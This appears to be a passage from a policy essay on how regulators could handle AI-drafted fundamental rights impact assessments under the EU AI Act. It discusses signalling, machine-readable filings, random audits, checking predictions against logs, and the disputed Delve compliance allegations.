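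A language model can also invent sensible alternatives, and reasons for rejecting them, after the team has already decided. The record should therefore show who proposed each alternative, when, and who rejected it. If a caseworker warned in March that the second-address signal would flag separated parents, the assessment should quote the warning next to the manager's reply.

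## What could regulators do with automated assessments?

When assessments are easy to draft, a well-written one is weaker evidence that its author took care. Regulators can make up for this by asking for evidence that is hard to fake, such as outside test results, and by comparing what deployers predicted with what their systems later did. Software could help them search and compare far more filings than their staff could study. But deployers can learn to write assessments that pass automated checks, and a regulator that finds a problem still needs the power to act on it.

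### What a filing is worth as evidence

A market surveillance authority learns something about the system from a FRIA's contents and can also draw a conclusion about the deployer. Writing a specific, well-argued assessment used to take a lot of work, which a careless deployer was less likely to do. Economists call such an action a signal, and it is informative because some organisations find it much easier than others.

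An invented example shows how automation can make a specific assessment a weaker sign that a deployer is careful. Suppose that 50 of 100 deployers are careful and the rest are careless. Without automated drafting, 80% of the careful deployers and 20% of the careless ones file a specific assessment. With it, those rates rise to 98% and 90%.

| | Careful deployers (of 50) | Careless deployers (of 50) | Chance that such a filer is careful |
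|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assessment, before automation | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Specific assessment, after automation | 49 | 45 | 52% |
| Specific assessment and outside test result, after automation | 39 | 9 | 81% |

Before automation, 80% of deployers that filed a specific assessment were careful, compared with 50% of all deployers. After automation, the figure is only about 52%, so the authority learns almost nothing about a deployer from a specific assessment. A vague assessment still suggests that a deployer is careless, but few deployers now file one. The authority used to receive 50 vague assessments, 40 of them from careless deployers. Now it receives six, five of them from careless deployers, and the other 45 careless deployers file specific assessments.

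The last row adds evidence that is harder to produce, a sound result from an outside tester who ran the system on cases the deployer had not seen. It assumes that 80% of the careful deployers with a specific assessment can also supply this result, but only 20% of the careless ones can. That restores the difference. A careless deployer can't get the result by asking a language model for it, because the deployer has to pay the tester and the system has to pass.

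The example assumes that the tool changes only the writing. If it also leads a careless deployer to notice a harm and fix it, the share of careful deployers rises, and the authority gains more than the table shows. Even a careless deployer's filing may list real harms that the authority can ask about.

Regulators can also make logs harder to falsify. Each month, the city that uses the housing-benefit system could compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from its log and send the code to the authority. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would produce a different code, so the authority could detect the change at an inspection. The code wouldn't prove that the original log was complete or true. Marino and Lane treat a false finding of compliance as an especially serious error, because nobody then repairs the system.

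### The case for automated compliance

Some legal scholars expect automation to make regulation better as well as cheaper. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will make compliance so cheap that lawmakers can treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Compliance here means the work of reading rules, assessing risks and writing reports, not the cost of changing a product. Ohm reviews the AI Act's compliance tasks and concludes that software can do at least part of each one.

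Ohm also cites a German copyright case against LAION, a non-profit that compiled links to billions of online images, which developers used to train AI. European law lets website owners opt out of some data mining if they do so in a "machine readable" way. A Hamburg court accepted an opt-out written in ordinary prose, because language models can now read such terms. The same reasoning could apply to impact assessments. Once software can compare flag rates across dozens of subgroups in minutes, a city will find it harder to argue that it lacked the staff to check.

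O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, make a similar but more cautious prediction. They generally disagree with each other about how strictly governments should regulate AI, but they see automation as a way to narrow that disagreement. They also cite official estimates that an American environmental impact statement costs between $250,000 and $2 million.

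Their main proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a law into force only when software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They illustrate it with an invented law against exporting AI models that would make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary found a tool that:

- determines whether the law covers a model, with error rates of at most 1% in each direction;
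- costs no more than $10,000 per model;
- is available to every regulated company on fair terms;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

A small company would then never face compliance costs that only a large one could afford. But dangerous models might appear before the tool does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and in a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they add that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding. The EU set a fixed start date for the FRIA instead of a trigger, so the duty begins whether or not the Commission's automated tool is ready.

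O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved compliance tool. Regulators might inspect these companies less often, or presume that they had complied unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection. O'Keefe and Frazier want several suppliers to compete, so that no single supplier can charge whatever it likes.

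This could work for a tool that tests a model directly, but it would be too generous for a tool that drafts FRIAs. In the example above, 45 of the 50 careless deployers could produce a good draft, and the authority would then inspect them less. By Edelman's account, American courts made a similar mistake when they treated employers' complaint procedures as a sign of fair treatment.

### Can software comply with a duty to think?

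Both papers accept that some tasks will be hard to automate. Ohm lists board scrutiny, review by an oversight committee, consultation with users or the public, and compliance with badly drafted rules. O'Keefe and Frazier list physical tasks such as guarding a data centre, some tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and compliance with any rule that requires a company to wait. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does.

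Their argument is strong where the law requires a measurable result. A regulator can estimate a tool's error rate by running the tool on models whose abilities are already known. It could check in the same way whether a FRIA tool computes flag rates correctly. But no answer key exists for whether the needless investigations are justified, so nobody can say whether a tool gets that question right 99% of the time.

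The argument is weakest for duties meant to make people deliberate. If a machine tests a model as accurately as an expert for a tenth of the price, the public gets the same protection for less money. But when a machine writes a city's reasons for using a fraud model and an official signs them unread, the city saves effort only by skipping the deliberation the duty was meant to require. O'Keefe and Frazier's paper is mainly about AI safety rules and does not discuss duties to deliberate. Ohm comes closer by listing tasks that require people to work with one another.

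Article 27 requires neither a committee nor a consultation. Nearly everything it does require is text and data, except for human oversight, which the deployer has to describe and then put into practice. By the reasoning behind Ohm's list, software could do almost all of this work. Lawmakers who want officials to deliberate would have to make deliberation a separate legal duty.

Regulators could look for useful requirements among the tasks that resist automation. A law could, for example, require 30 days between publishing an assessment and launching the system. O'Keefe and Frazier class waiting periods as a cost that AI cannot reduce, but this one would give tenants' groups time to read the assessment and object. It would also delay useful systems, so it would make most sense for those that can take away someone's income or home.

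Even a rule that requires people to meet can be reduced to paperwork. Ohm writes that such rules "cannot be fully automated, by definition", which is true of the meeting itself, but the evidence for it can be automated. A board can approve an AI-written paper in two minutes, and software can write a convincing record of a long debate. A regulator who sees only that record cannot tell whether the debate took place.

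### Who will read the filings?

Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the authority, but does not require the authority to read, respond to or approve the assessment. The deployer does not have to wait for an answer before using the system. Elsewhere, the AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities adequate money and staff, including people who understand fundamental rights, but sets no minimum number of staff.

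The number of filings is hard to forecast because systems already on the market may be exempt from the duty for years, deployers can reuse assessments in "similar cases", and providers can argue that a system is not high-risk. If an authority received 3,000 FRIAs a year and had five reviewers who each worked 200 days, it would have 1,000 working days, or a third of a day for each filing. That is enough time to read a document and notice a gap, but not to obtain the logs, question a caseworker and find out whether the document is true.

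Automation could make this worse, because software can also produce updates. If every deployer in the example sent a new version each month, the authority would receive 36,000 documents a year. O'Keefe and Frazier write that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data under disclosure rules, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold those companies to account. New York City enforced its hiring-audit law poorly even though it had far fewer documents to check.

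Regulators will therefore want software of their own, and some already use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for the US federal body that studies how agencies work, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to find suspicious filings and insider trading, and how the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software for selecting facilities to inspect. In both cases the software identifies where people should look, and an authority could use the same approach for FRIAs.

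### Filings that software can compare

Such software works best on machine-readable filings, which put each fact in a labelled field with a fixed definition. A FRIA could have fields for the model's version, the number of claims it scored, the flag rate for each group, the median time caseworkers spend on a flagged claim, the share of flags that caseworkers overrule, and each harm the deployer considered.

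The authority benefits from comparing deployers. Suppose 50 cities use the same benefits system, and 30 of them list separated parents with two addresses as an affected group. The authority could ask the other 20 why they did not. Comparison can also show who should fix a problem. If flag rates for one group are high in all 50 cities, the fault is probably in the provider's model, but if they are high in only two, those cities may have changed a setting.

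Regulators could also detect boilerplate by looking for identical facts across assessments. If 20 cities of different sizes all report that caseworkers spend four minutes on each flagged claim, they have probably copied the figure from the provider. Looking for identical paragraphs would be less reliable, because a language model can reword the same paragraph 50 times, and the cities, which use the same product, can legitimately share some text.

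Deployers may also improve the number in a field without fixing the underlying problem. Caseworkers who know that the authority looks at review times could leave each case open on the screen for five minutes. The numbers also depend on definitions, so a city that counts only written complaints will look better than one that also counts phone calls. A harm with no field may be left out, as some risks were in the EU institutions' data protection templates. The form should therefore keep space for free text, and the authority should revise the fields as it learns.

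Combining the fields into a single compliance score would be a mistake. Marino and Lane reject such a score because it does not show what needs repair. A score would also let a city offset a high rate of wrong flags with good paperwork on training.

### When AI reads what AI wrote

O'Keefe and Frazier look forward to a company's AI being able to get guidance from a regulator's AI almost at once. The regulator could design its system so that no official read the company's confidential information unless a dispute arose. Fast answers would help a small town that wants to know whether its planned appeal procedure is adequate and cannot wait months for a letter. They also say that many government tasks should be left to people alone.

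Using this arrangement for a whole FRIA, however, could mean that no person at either the deployer or the authority reads the assessment. If both use similar models, both may miss the separated parents, and the authority's approval would add false confidence.

Deployers could also test and revise their FRIAs before submitting them. Marino and Lane propose a pair of programs, one that inspects an AI system for violations and another that repairs them. The two run in turn until the first finds no violations. This is a sensible way to fix a faulty dataset, but the second program may also edit documentation, and a deployer could run the same loop on its FRIA. If it had a copy of the authority's screening software, it could rewrite the text until it passed without changing the AI system. The authority could make this harder by checking claims against logs and by varying which claims it checks.

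Ohm also warns that if neither side has to do the reading, lawmakers may write rules too complex for people to understand, and companies will answer with equally complex filings. Ohm wants lawmakers to keep regulation "human-scale" even when software could handle more complex rules. That matters for FRIAs because claimants, tenants' groups and judges also need to be able to read them.

Adding an official at the end of the process is not enough to solve this. Karanicolas calls the usual "human in the loop" unsatisfactory because people do not always review automated decisions meaningfully. An official who sees 3,000 automated approvals a year will probably stop opening the files.

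Still, an AI reader is better than none, and many filings would otherwise go unread. It can detect that a filer promised four minutes of review on page 12 but logged only 40 seconds. The authority should treat the results as a guide to where to look, and should also check a random sample of the filings that passed to find out what the software misses.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute over security reports shows what can go wrong when customers accept a document without checking the evidence behind it. Many companies won't buy software from a supplier without a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, an American start-up valued at $300 million, promised to use AI agents to get its clients through these audits in days instead of weeks or months.

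On 18 March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for a former client accused Delve of faking compliance. The writer alleged that Delve had fabricated "evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened", according to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* in the business magazine Inc. The writer also claimed that auditors approved reports without properly verifying them, and that the product relied on pre-filled templates and hardly used AI. The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet that allegedly linked to hundreds of clients' reports. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) relays the claim that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and only the client's name and logo changed.

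Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it does not issue reports, but collects evidence and supplies drafts, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinion. It also said that overlapping language is normal because clients follow the same standards, that its templates for minutes and policies are only "starting points", and that it has more than 120 automated integrations. In April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had by then removed Delve from its directory.

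The allegations were still unproven in May, as Chio acknowledged. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking suppliers, and some people have speculated that the anonymous writer has ties to a competitor. Wispr Flow, a Delve client, said an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation". That suggests Wispr Flow's paperwork did not match its practice, but not that Delve fabricated anything.

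Delve is partly right about overlapping language. Two companies that use the same controls should describe them in much the same words, so their reports would legitimately have a high boilerplate share on a swap test. Near-identical text therefore cannot settle the dispute. The more serious allegation is that drafts contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. An investigator could check that by comparing the dates on the drafts with the dates of the tests.

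If the allegations are true, they show a weakness in relying on outside test results, which are hard to fake only if the tester is independent and actually runs the test. A deployer could choose a lenient tester, or a tester could sell approvals cheaply to everyone, and the third row of the signalling table would then look like the second. An authority that accepts outside tests would therefore have to inspect the testers too. The deployer may also be a victim, because it may believe that its supplier did the work, but a deployer that buys an FRIA should still be responsible for it.

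### Random audits

A regulator that cannot check every filing can check a few thoroughly. The invented authority could spend ten days on each of 60 randomly chosen FRIAs, which would use 600 of its 1,000 working days and leave about an hour for each remaining FRIA. In that time, auditors could recompute the city's figures from its original logs, compare the date of the assessment with the date of the contract, and talk to caseworkers and claimants.

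Regulators could also interview the official who signed the assessment. Someone who took part in the decision should be able to explain without notes why the city rejected a simpler rule and which objection was hardest to answer. An official who signed an AI-written draft without reading it would struggle. An interview is one of the few tests of whether deliberation took place, though officials can prepare for it, and a nervous one may do badly despite having taken part.

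Random selection also lets the authority apply the results to all deployers. If the auditors found serious errors in 12 of the 60 filings, the authority could estimate the overall rate at 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 30%. It could not estimate that rate from complaints or from filings its software had flagged as suspicious, though it should still investigate those separately.

The weakness of random audits is that most careless deployers will never face one. Suppose a deployer saves €20,000 by skipping the real work. It has a 2% chance of an audit, and the auditors detect carelessness 80% of the time, so its chance of getting caught is 1.6%. To remove the financial incentive, the penalty would have to be at least

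€20,000 ÷ (0.02 × 0.80) = €1.25 million.

If the authority audited 10% of filings instead, a fine of €250,000 would be enough. Fines work less well on public bodies, because they move public money from one budget to another. The AI Act also lets each member state decide how far to fine public bodies. A published audit that names the responsible office may worry a city more than a fine.

### Checking predictions against logs

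Software also makes it much easier to check an assessment's predictions. An authority could require every FRIA to contain a few numerical predictions, such as the city's prediction that the ratio between two groups' flag rates will not exceed 1.25. Each would come with a date and the log field needed to test it, so the authority's own software could check them all.

This design makes it less of a problem that text takes little effort to produce. A language model can write confident predictions for a deployer that knows nothing about its system, but those predictions will often be wrong.

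The check has to allow for chance. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of flagging each claim, whichever of two groups it comes from, and one group is four times as large as the other. Random variation alone would break the 1.25 limit about 4% of the time with 10,000 claims, and about half the time with 1,000. A small town therefore needs either a longer period or a wider limit. Otherwise, the authority would wrongly accuse many deployers.

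Deployers will also be tempted to make predictions that cannot fail, for example that no group's flag rate will exceed ten times another's. The authority could prevent this by choosing some of the measures itself and by comparing each city's limits with those of similar cities. It should penalise a deployer that saw its prediction fail and did nothing, but not one that was merely wrong, since that would encourage vague predictions.

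### Publication, false statements and the power to stop

Publishing assessments lets people whom the authority does not have to pay, such as tenants' advisers, read them too. Karanicolas argues that agencies using AI in enforcement should at least publish their risk assessments, withholding only information whose release would clearly do more harm than good. The report adds that agencies may also have to translate technical material into accessible formats. AI could do some of that work.

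The AI Act requires public authorities to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but with only a summary of the findings from the fundamental rights impact assessment. The summary is the part of an assessment most likely to read the same for every city. Outsiders would learn more from the full list of affected groups, the predictions and the later results.

Penalties for false statements would give deployers a reason to read what software writes for them. But the Act's specific fine for misleading an authority covers only information supplied "in reply to a request". It may not cover a FRIA that a deployer files under its ordinary duty, although national rules could. An authority could probably make the fine apply by asking the deployers it audits to confirm their main figures in writing. Such a penalty also works only against statements definite enough to be false. An authority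 could almost never show that "Appropriate oversight is in place" is false, so it would have to insist on numbers and names.

Regulators' strongest tool is the power to stop a system. If an authority finds that an AI system endangers fundamental rights, it can order corrective action and, if that fails, take the system off its national market. The authority needs evidence of a risk to use this power, so a poor FRIA would not normally be enough. A failed prediction could supply that evidence. If the city had promised to suspend the system when one group's flag rate passed a stated limit, and the log showed that the rate had passed the limit and the city had kept using the system, the authority would have a specific reason to step in.
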